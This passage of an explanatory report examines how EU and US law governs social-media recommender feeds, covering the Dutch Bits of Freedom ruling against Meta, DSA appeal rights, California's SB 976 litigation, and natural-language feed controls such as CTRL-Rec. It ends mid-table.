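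A platform can explain its main parameters without publishing the weights, as X has done, so the explanation may not help anyone work out why a particular post came first. Facebook's page on the main parameters for its notifications even appeared blank until an update in March 2025, according to a caption in the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026).

Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. This option doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular videos in the country would seem to comply, although it would be of little use to someone who wants to see their friends' posts.

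Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers and designers call such interfaces dark patterns.

Article 38 required Meta to offer a feed without profiling, and Article 27 required it to make that feed easy to reach. Neither article states how long a user's choice must last. On 2 October 2025 the court decided that it must last until the user changes it. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that selecting a feed takes a deliberate action, and that someone who merely opens another section has not decided to undo that choice. The court also thought that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25 and to the purpose of Articles 27 and 38.

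Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice of feed at least ten times, and most people would soon give up, even though Meta could say they were always free to choose again. The court's reading goes slightly beyond the wording of Article 27, but without it the right would be of little use.

### The order and the appeals

The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for Dutch users. The apps and websites had to keep a user's choice of a feed not based on profiling, even after the user moved to another section or closed the app. Meta also had to make that choice easy to find on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page on Android phones, and in Reels on both services. The court cited Meta's own comments sections, where users could press "For you" or "Latest", as a model.

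If Meta missed the deadline, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta argued that any order should end after the election, because the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. As Fabbri points out, accepting both arguments would have meant Meta never had to comply. The court replied that the DSA also protects users' choice outside election periods.

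Meta appealed, and on 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta had explained that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy and security tests, as well as approval from Apple and Google. The court accepted that a quicker temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk. This was a reasonable view of the engineering, but Dutch voters still had the old design during the election.

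Meta now lets Dutch users keep a chronological feed. It made the changes on 6 January 2026, six days late, but bugs delayed them until mid-March for about 4 per cent of users.

Meta withdrew its main objections shortly before the appeal hearing, so the judges mostly considered whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would now reach the maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and could then ignore the order without further penalty.

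Bits of Freedom did not win everything. It argued that the small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, but the judges thought people would recognise it as a common symbol for a menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that users lose features when they leave the profiled feed, but the judges refused to consider this because it had not made a legal claim about it. The court therefore did not order Meta to restore those features, and a user may still have to give up useful ones to get a chronological feed.

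Meta still denies that it broke the law and has announced full proceedings on the question. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri wrote in July 2026 that a ruling for Meta could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU.

Only users in the Netherlands have benefited so far, as Bits of Freedom complained in EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). Someone in Antwerp has the same rights under the DSA, but no court has ordered Meta to respect them there. The Dutch government, in an answer to parliament published by Officiële bekendmakingen, said the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means.

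Meta said the issue was one for the European Commission and regulators, "not for courts in individual countries". Fabbri rejects this as a legal argument, because people can enforce the DSA through private lawsuits. *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) describes this case as one of the first such lawsuits to succeed. But Meta has a practical point, because if courts in 27 countries each designed a menu for Instagram, the menus would probably differ. The Commission could prevent that by explaining what Article 27 requires, but had not done so by July.

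The ruling also leaves the profiled feed as the default. A Dutch teenager who joins Instagram today may follow dozens of recommended accounts before discovering the other feed, and will still be following them after switching, as on X.

### When a platform removes a post

The DSA's rules on removals involve a longer procedure. Suppose a woman in Lisbon films a street protest and posts the video on Instagram, which removes it for showing violence.

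She can start with Instagram's terms. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their content rules in clear language and explain how they enforce them, including any use of automated systems and human review. They must apply the rules carefully and consider users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. If the terms allow violent images shared as news, she has some basis for contesting the removal.

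Under Article 17, Instagram must send her a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule or law she allegedly broke, give the facts behind the decision, say whether an automated system played a part, and explain how she can challenge the decision. A message saying only that the video "violated community standards" would not be enough. The duty also applies when a platform demotes a post, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people.

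Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Instagram free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so Instagram can't leave it entirely to software. If her complaint shows that the removal was unjustified, Instagram must reverse it without undue delay. Very small companies are exempt from these duties.

If Instagram rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. She can choose any certified body that handles this kind of dispute, and she could also have gone to one without complaining to Instagram first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. She pays at most a nominal fee, and Instagram pays the body's charges if she wins. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover Instagram's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

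The body may decide that the video should return, but it can't force Instagram to restore it. Article 21 requires the platform to take part in good faith but expressly denies these bodies the power to impose a binding settlement. This limit is sensible because a binding decision would let an organisation chosen by the user overrule the platform without a judge. She can still go to court, but few people would sue over one video.

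Even a successful complaint may come too late. If Instagram restores the protest video after three months, it will be available as a record, but hardly anyone will watch it as news.

### People who wanted to see the post

The DSA offers much less to someone who wanted to watch the protest video. Its procedures are mainly for the person who posted an item and the person who reported it.

| | Person who posted the video | Person who reported it | Person who wanted to watch it |
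|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the platform | Statement of reasons | Notice of the decision on the report | None |
| Complaint to the platform | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Outside dispute body | Yes | Yes | Only if the decision was addressed to them |
| Complaint to the national regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry is marked "unclear" because of the Act's wording. Article 20 gives "recipients of the service" the right to complain, and that term can include people who use a platform only to look for information. But a viewer receives no statement of reasons and may not know that a video has been removed. Article 21 covers only people to whom the platform addressed its decision, which will rarely include a viewer.

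A viewer can complain to the national regulator, but only by arguing that the platform broke the DSA. The regulator might investigate whether Instagram handles complaints properly, but it is unlikely to rule on one video. The European Commission runs a public database of statements of reasons, in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. Platforms must leave personal data out of their entries, so a viewer would struggle to find the entry for a particular video. The viewer's practical options are to ask the person who posted the video to appeal, or to look for a copy elsewhere.

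Viewers' interests have some legal weight. In the case against Meta, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression, and allowed Bits of Freedom to defend it for every Dutch user. An organisation could perhaps bring a similar case about a platform's general practice of removing a certain kind of post, but that would be a large undertaking for a viewer who wants to see a removed video.

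### Whether appeals change anything

Critics call these rights procedural because they give users a way to object but no guarantee of a good decision. Platforms still write most of the rules, and they judge the first complaint themselves.

According to the European Commission, platforms reversed tens of millions of moderation decisions in the first two years, about three in ten of those that users challenged through internal complaints. Outside bodies handled about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed.

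These shares don't measure how often moderation is wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform has made a mistake, and a spammer with a thousand deleted posts may not bother. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, many about spam or product listings, so a low rate of appeal doesn't by itself show that users have given up. A decision by an outside body also doesn't prove that the platform restored anything.

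But complaining does get some people their posts or accounts back, as the reversal rate of about 30 per cent shows. The criticism that people rarely use their rights is stronger for the outside bodies, since users sent platforms thousands of internal complaints for every dispute they took to one of these bodies. Some users will have been satisfied with the platform's answer. Others probably didn't know they could go further, or no longer cared by the time the platform replied.

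### Duties that don't depend on a complaint

Articles 34 and 35 are meant to protect even users who never complain or open a settings menu. At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children or people's health. The assessment must cover their recommender systems, and the platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks. They may have to change a design or a ranking even if every post it promotes is legal.

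The European Commission used these duties in its preliminary findings on TikTok, and made similar findings about Meta in July 2026. It thought Meta had not properly assessed how highly personalised recommendations and other features could encourage compulsive use. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and Meta could face fines of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

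A change of this kind would reach far more people than a new setting, because everyone on the service would get it. But Articles 34 and 35 don't define how much risk is too much or which designs are acceptable, and the company is the first to assess its own product. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to react to platforms' designs rather than specify a compliant feed itself, because companies could easily challenge its specification on technical grounds. Users then have to wait for an investigation to learn whether a feature is lawful, and they have no individual right to have it removed.

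### Whether people find and use the controls

Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether people will use the control they have won. The European Commission does not seem to know either. In August 2025, about two years after it began enforcing these rules against the largest platforms, it invited bids for research into how often users switch to a feed without profiling, give explicit feedback or change other settings.

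The audits the DSA requires don't fill the gap because, as *Beyond the Checkbox* argues, they overlook users' experience. In his thesis, Fabbri argues for studying people as they use the controls, and he built a short-video site to do so. It had sliders for topics and for the variety of recommendations, and let users decide how many videos each of two algorithms would choose. He measured how much effort the controls took and how much control people felt they had. Effort matters because a setting can comply with the law and still be too much trouble to use.

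American evidence gives some reason for doubt. Many of the YouTube users in Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey had never heard of "Not interested", a button much simpler than a choice between recommender systems. But on X, about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen the chronological feed. X put its two feeds in adjacent tabs, while Meta had put one behind a logo, so low use of a hidden control is weak evidence of how many people want it.

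Meta could use the Dutch order to measure this by comparing the share of users on the chronological feed before and after 6 January 2026, and by comparing Dutch users with those in Belgium, where it did not have to make the change. A large increase would show that the old design had been stopping people from using a feed they wanted. If the share changed little, users might be satisfied with Meta's ranking, unaware of the alternative or reluctant to lose features, and Meta would need to ask them to find out which.

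Even a lasting choice of feed gives users only coarse control over recommendations. Trattner notes that Articles 27 and 38 don't give users a general right to reset what a recommender has learned about them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback that has a quick and lasting effect, but they are voluntary. An adult who wants to keep personalized recommendations but remove one mistaken interest has no clear right to do so.

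### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would give users a way to turn off individual features. The act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member country. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), it and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

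Article 17 of the proposal, which is unrelated to Article 17 of the DSA, covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for consecutive daily use, and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. A viewer could then stop the next video from starting automatically but keep personal recommendations, whereas switching to a feed without profiling changes all the recommendations.

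The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. She works for the campaign network European Digital Rights and objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from features companies have designed and tested to hold their attention. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted such features to be opt-in. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure doesn't show what most Europeans want.

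Domínguez de Olazábal fears that, as with cookie banners, inconvenient controls will annoy people until politicians weaken the rules. That concern is fair for a law that asks people to make many separate choices, and the Dutch case shows how a company can make even a single choice tiresome. But a switch that stays off once people turn it off would be very different from a banner on every website.

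Two rules in the proposal could help. Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every business that sells to consumers online, and a list of specific banned practices would include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The DSA's ban covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection laws already cover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 29 would also prohibit designs that undermine compliance with the new duties, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). An autoplay switch that turned itself back on whenever someone opened the app would be an obvious target.

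The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the whole category. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause it. He also asked whether a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use would also classify books and television as addictive.

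Grady is right that spending a lot of time on something doesn't make it an addiction. That objection would matter a great deal if the Commission wanted to ban autoplay, but it matters less for an off switch. Lukoff and colleagues found that autoplay tended to weaken YouTube users' sense of control, and people can want the next video to wait until they press play without being addicted. Anyone who enjoys autoplay could leave it on.

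Making "off" the default would need stronger evidence, since it would change the service for people who are content with it, though they could turn autoplay back on. Under the current proposal, the Commission has in effect decided that people who dislike autoplay should have to change the setting.

The rules will not take effect soon. When the Commission published the proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions on it. They may change the article on addictive design. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Consumer groups doubt that it would do so quickly. The group Euroconsumers said in Kitson (2026), *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, that "strong rules only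 matter if they are properly enforced".

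## American courts on feeds as speech and as products

In the United States, a law about how platforms rank posts has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Social media companies argue that a feed is their own speech, like a newspaper's choice of stories. If courts agree, states will find it hard to change how feeds work. People who say the apps harmed them argue that a feed is a product, and that its maker should pay for a dangerous design, as a carmaker might have to. Since 2024, courts have accepted parts of both arguments.

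### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to limit what large platforms could do to users' posts. With a few exceptions, Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. Florida barred platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates, and from acting against a news organisation because of what it had published. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept Florida's law on hold. Another said that moderating posts was "not speech" and ruled that Texas could enforce its law.

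The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both decisions for a technical reason in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so it had to show that their unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed their constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little beyond Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had determined whether the laws also covered Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or how Uber runs.

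All nine justices agreed to send the cases back. Five of them also joined the whole of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed. In earlier cases the Court had ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. Kagan reasoned that a platform likewise creates something of its own, which the First Amendment protects, when it selects and arranges other people's posts. She wrote that a platform doesn't lose this protection by accepting nearly everything, since the parade organisers had also turned away very few groups.

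Texas said it wanted a better balance of views on the platforms. The Court replied that correcting the balance of private speech is not the government's job, and thought Texas probably could not enforce its law against the main feeds.

RealClearBooks' *A Dangerous Victory For Social Media Companies* (2024) complains that this gives companies "carte blanche" to moderate or censor. It does mean that the state won't help a reader who wants to see a removed post. But the Texas law would have hurt readers who like a platform because it demotes racist posts. The platform would have had to stop, because demoting posts for their viewpoint would have broken the law. Neither outcome lets the two groups of readers have different rules.

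Kagan's reasoning relied partly on a case about rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, so an American version of Britain's prominence rules for television apps would at least face First Amendment review. A law requiring platforms to explain removals, as European law does, would face the same review. Texas and Florida both passed such laws, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether explaining millions of decisions a day was too great a burden. The Supreme Court did not resolve the disagreement.

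### Feeds that follow behaviour

Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, asked in a separate opinion what should happen if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

Campaigners disagree about how much the decision protects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) stresses that the Constitution protects customised feeds, even automated ones, when a platform follows its own content rules. McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) argues that the Court protected little more than the enforcement of those rules, and that companies will have to prove that any other ranking is expression. McBrien works for the Electronic Privacy Information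 Center (EPIC), which later supported California in court.

The footnote is hard to interpret mainly because of the word "solely". Every large platform removes some posts before it ranks the rest, so no major feed responds only to behaviour, and the footnote, read literally, would exclude almost nothing. If it instead covers the part of a ranking that depends on behaviour, it could apply to most of what people see on TikTok.

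### California's rules for minors

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, became law in September 2024. It regulates "addictive feeds", defined as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform may not give such a feed to someone it knows is under 18 unless a parent gives verified consent.

Even with parental consent, a child's personalised feed is limited to one hour a day until the parent changes the setting. SB 976 also requires platforms to let parents make an unpersonalised feed the child's default. The law does not itself set that default, although some reports have said it does.

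Under SB 976's exemptions, a platform can still answer a search, deliver posts from a creator the user has expressly asked for, and play the next item in a creator's series if the user presses play. It can also move posts up or down when the user clearly asks it to. The law therefore mainly restricts the use of implicit signals. A 15-year-old in Fresno whose parents have not consented can follow a football club and see its videos, but TikTok can't fill the feed with football just because the teenager watched three clips to the end.

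NetChoice challenged this law too. Courts blocked several parts of it, including limits on notifications and a default that hid the number of likes. But in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, let the rules on feeds stand. It said that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect what users have shown they prefer. A court would have to examine each company's feed to see where it fell in that range, so NetChoice, as a trade association, could not bring the case for its members.

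Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately and described their systems in detail. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose*, the judge used this detail against them.

### The mirror

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules while the lawsuits continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He thought the companies were unlikely to show that their personalised feeds express anything.

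Davila divided each company's system into two stages. In the first, the platform removes or demotes posts that break its rules. People wrote those rules, which reflect moral judgments, such as that hate speech is bad. *Moody* protects this stage, and SB 976 does not regulate it. In the second stage, the system scores the remaining items by predicting how the user will respond.

The companies said that they also convey a message at this stage, roughly that the user will find these videos interesting. Davila answered that the companies let a calculation about the user determine what is interesting rather than deciding it themselves, so the result is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform that shows someone cat videos has not concluded that cats are good.

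It also did not help the companies that their engineers design the models and choose the goal. Davila accepted that people set a goal such as engagement, but thought that pursuing it was not a message.

The companies also argued that SB 976 violates young people's own right to receive information. Davila replied that the law removes nothing and that minors can still search. Searching alone would be a poor substitute on a service as large as TikTok, which told the court that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos to it in 2025. But the exemptions also allow videos from followed creators and lists that don't depend on the viewer, so teenagers without parental consent aren't limited to searching.

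### Whether a feed is a mirror

The mirror is a poor description of how feeds behave. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that users rated lower than those in a chronological feed. Epstein and colleagues found that X tended to promote posts expressing values the user cared about less. What a feed shows also depends on the weights the platform chooses.

Davila's legal conclusion may still be right. A weight on replies raises any post that people are likely to answer, whether it supports a tax or opposes it. The company's choice of weight affects users, but it may not express any view about taxes. Li and Gao called X's weights a judgment by the platform, but a judgment about what to count doesn't necessarily communicate a message.

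The companies' best reply is that newspapers also print what their readers like, and nobody thinks an editor loses constitutional protection by printing a popular crossword. Davila would presumably point out that an editor knows what is in the paper, whereas he describes the algorithms as "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content". That distinction may not last, because a platform could have a language model read every post and rank it by a written standard of quality, which would look much more like editing.

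Meta told the court that there was no material distinction between algorithms that moderate and algorithms that personalise. The general formula for a recommender's score helps to show how far this is true. It can be written with the terms that depend on the user *u* separate from those that depend only on the item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ(*u*, *i*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ × *g*ⱼ(*i*)

The first sum contains predictions about the viewer, such as the chance that they will finish the video. The second contains terms that are the same for everyone, such as a penalty for clickbait. Suppose a dance video gets 12 points from the first sum and 1 from the second, while a science video gets 5 and 4. In a personalised feed, the dance video ranks higher, by 13 to 9. If the platform drops the first sum for a child whose parents haven't consented, the science video ranks higher, by 4 to 1.

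Meta is right that a single score can combine both kinds of judgment. Davila describes filtering posts first and then ranking them, which is too simple for a platform that demotes posts as it ranks them. But SB 976 doesn't depend on that separation, because a company can remove the part of the score based on the user's data and keep the rest. This is harder if one large model produces the whole score at once, since the company might then have to train another model without the user's data.

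Davila's approach oddly gives a feed more protection from regulation the more it overrides its users' tastes to promote its owner's opinions. A company could therefore try to escape laws like SB 976 by adding more of its own views to the ranking. Davila tried to prevent this by saying that some moderation doesn't turn the whole feed into expression, but he did not say how much would.

### What platforms must do now

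The companies appealed and asked for the rules to be suspended during the appeal. Davila refused in late August because they had "not shown that they will suffer irreparable harm" (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In October, California told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 6 November (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026).

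Platforms must therefore comply now for users they know to be under 18. From January 2027 they must also assess whether their Californian users are minors, so adults may have to prove their age to keep a personalised feed.

A second law, AB 1709, goes further by prohibiting platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to anyone under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass 'Addictive' Features Ban* (2026). It also restricts autoplay. Rijo (2026) reports in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* that the state can seek up to $50,000 per child.

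| | SB 976 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Personalised feed | Needs a parent's consent, with a one-hour default limit | Banned |
| Who can lift the restriction | A verified parent | Nobody |
| Position in November 2026 | In force during the appeal | Due to start in January 2027 |

Meta, Google and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) says the companies object that the law overrides both their editorial discretion and parents' choices. The objection about parents' choices is stronger against AB 1709 than it could have been against SB 976, which leaves the decision to parents.

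### The verdict in Los Angeles

K.G.M., a young woman known in court by her initials, sued Meta and Google under existing law over the design of their platforms, saying she had become addicted to them as a child. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies liable for harming her health by making their services addictive. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

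The companies asked the judge for a new trial or a ruling in their favour despite the verdict. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed, and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Focusing on design helps plaintiffs avoid Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The law would usually be an obstacle to a claim that Instagram harmed someone by showing a particular video, but it may not block a claim about the app's endless feed, because Instagram built the feed itself.

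Design and content are difficult to separate when proving harm. Endless scrolling through dull videos would probably hook nobody, so the design does harm only in combination with what people post. A plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the same posts would have done less harm in a differently designed app. California has a similar problem with SB 976. At a hearing in June, the state gave the example of a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state's argument is about ranking, but the example is persuasive mainly because of what was in the video.

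Statistics can't settle who is right about K.G.M. or any other individual. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* says that young people who spend more time online have more severe symptoms of depression. Time online may cause some of this, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. A jury in a civil case decides what is more likely than not for one person, and its verdict is weak evidence about everyone else.

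Higher courts have yet to decide how far Section 230 reaches. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that the law does not protect Meta from the state's claims about design, according to PPC Land. In August the Ninth Circuit turned away Meta's appeal in a large group of addiction cases, saying that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the decision lets about 2,400 lawsuits proceed without a ruling on whether the defence will work.

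The number of cases matters more to the companies than the size of K.G.M.'s award. If 2,400 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many will lose or settle for less, but the possibility gives Meta and Google a reason to change their designs before any legislature requires it.

A verdict is a clumsy way to improve a feed, however. It compensates one person for past harm but doesn't specify which feature the company should remove. Meta could respond by letting users turn off autoplay, or by adding a warning that helps its defense in the next trial but does little for users. Users who want to get rid of autoplay but were never harmed have no grounds to sue.

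### Who gains control

Treating a feed as speech limits the laws a state can pass for users who want different rules, but it doesn't rule out all of them. Texas failed because it wanted to change the mix of opinions, and the Court in *Moody* accepted that other government interests in social media could be valid. A law requiring platforms to offer a chronological tab, and to keep it on for people who chose it, would let each user decide. A court might uphold that law even if it considered the ranked feed to be speech, since the company could still offer its own version too. The companies would answer that the state was forcing them to publish a version of the feed they didn't want.

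If a feed is a product, legislators have more freedom to regulate it, and some will want to use that freedom to influence what people see. SB 976 poses fairly little risk of this because it treats football, politics and make-up tutorials alike. But if a law banned personalisation only for posts about abortion, the people who write and read those posts would have their own First Amendment objections, whether or not the ranking counts as speech.

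A rule about ranking can change the mix of posts people see even if it mentions no subject, as the experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and X showed. A legislature that knew these results could choose such a rule for its political effects and describe it as a safety measure. Courts should therefore examine the reasons for the law as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did with Texas's law.

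SB 976, which California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, says puts "families in control", gives that control to parents. A 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to get personalised recommendations. If her parent has agreed but she later wants to turn them off, perhaps because the feed keeps returning to dieting, the rules that Davila upheld require a tool for her parent to do this but none for her. She would have to ask her parent, who might then learn why she wanted the change. European law lets users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and California could give teenagers the same choice without reducing their parents' control.

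## Feeds that follow what users ask for

A girl whose feed keeps showing her dieting content may want to remove that and keep everything else. In Europe, Article 38 of the DSA entitles her to a feed without profiling, but switching to it would also take away her football and music recommendations. In 2025 and 2026, several platforms began letting users describe what they want in ordinary sentences, which could in principle let her remove only the dieting content.

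Facebook's older controls are much cruder. In 2022 it added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts, and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Someone who presses "Not interested" on a video of a shouting chef may be tired of cooking, of that chef or of shouting. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Shape Your Feed* that such buttons are too coarse to distinguish a dislike of the topic from a dislike of the creator or the tone.

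### Requests in the user's own words

Facebook introduced a feature called Your Algorithm on 13 October 2026. Users add or remove interests by typing into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The changes affect both the main feed and Reels (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). A language model interprets the text, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. But Trattner points out that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, so asking for no more diet videos makes them less likely to appear but may not exclude them.

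Instagram's feature of the same name works from a list of topics. Instagram draws up the list from the user's activity, and the user can then edit it. Social Media Today reports that Instagram tested the feature on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later brought it to the main feed.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post addressed to "Dear Algo". Each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples include seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet. Three days suits a basketball game, but someone trying to avoid posts about betting would have to repeat the public request about 120 times a year.

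YouTube has tested a custom feed that starts from a viewer's written description. Letting viewers type a request instead of pressing a button doesn't by itself change YouTube's policy of not filtering out whole topics.

All these companies still decide what a request means. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter asked Instagram for snowboarding and soon saw a clip labelled "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing. That mistake is trivial, and better models will make fewer like it. But when the reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of, Instagram returned an error message, though it could presumably recognise an advertisement more easily than a snowboard. Meta's *User Control*, a page that lists the company's settings, accurately describes them as ways for people to "inform" their experience.

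#### How long a request should last

Trattner argues that users can't tell when a request will stop working if the platform treats it as one more signal. A user types the request once but produces new viewing data every few seconds. On TikTok, renewed viewing brought a rejected topic back in a third of the audit's runs. A written rejection could fade in the same way if the platform only adds it to the score.

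The pauses and exclusions that Trattner proposes would not fade in this way, but he would let softer requests, such as "show me less of this", adapt to later behaviour. He also wants platforms to explain how they have interpreted a request, let the user correct the interpretation, and tell the user what will fill the gap. Someone who pauses disaster videos, for example, might want to know beforehand that celebrity news could replace them.

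Permanent requests have a drawback too, because people forget what they asked for. A request to avoid politics during an election could still be hiding political news two years later. A short expiry period solves this but also discards requests that people still want. A dated list of active requests, with a button to delete each one, would help people remove the ones they had forgotten and keep the rest.

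### How CTRL-Rec turns a request into a ranking

CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues developed, adds a written request to the formula that recommenders already use. If *r* is the request, then:

score(*u*, *i*, *r*) = engagement score(*u*, *i*) + *w* × *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

Here *v* is an estimate of how well item *i* satisfies user *u*'s request, and *w* is the weight the platform gives to requests.

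A large language model could estimate *v* by reading the request alongside each item, but on a platform with a billion videos, it would have to make a billion judgments for each request. Carroll and colleagues therefore have a large model make a limited number of judgments in advance, and train smaller models to imitate it.

The researchers built their version for films. One language model wrote requests of ten kinds, ranging from a mood for one evening to a lasting preference. A second language model scored how well randomly chosen films fitted the requests, which produced 220,000 examples. The researchers used these to train two smaller models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a film. To estimate the score the second language model would give, the service multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It can prepare the films'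 lists in advance, so each new request needs only one run of the request model and some quick arithmetic.

Because this takes little computation, the system can also use the request to select candidate items. Reordering alone can't help someone who asks for long history documentaries if the candidates don't include any.

Suppose a viewer who mostly watches thrillers asks for "a gentle film about food". In this simplified example, each list has only two numbers, one for gentleness and one for food. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers don't have such clear labels.) The request becomes 0.8 and 0.6. A quiet restaurant drama has 0.7 and 0.6, so its fit is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92.

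| | Numbers for the film | Fit with the request | Engagement score | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
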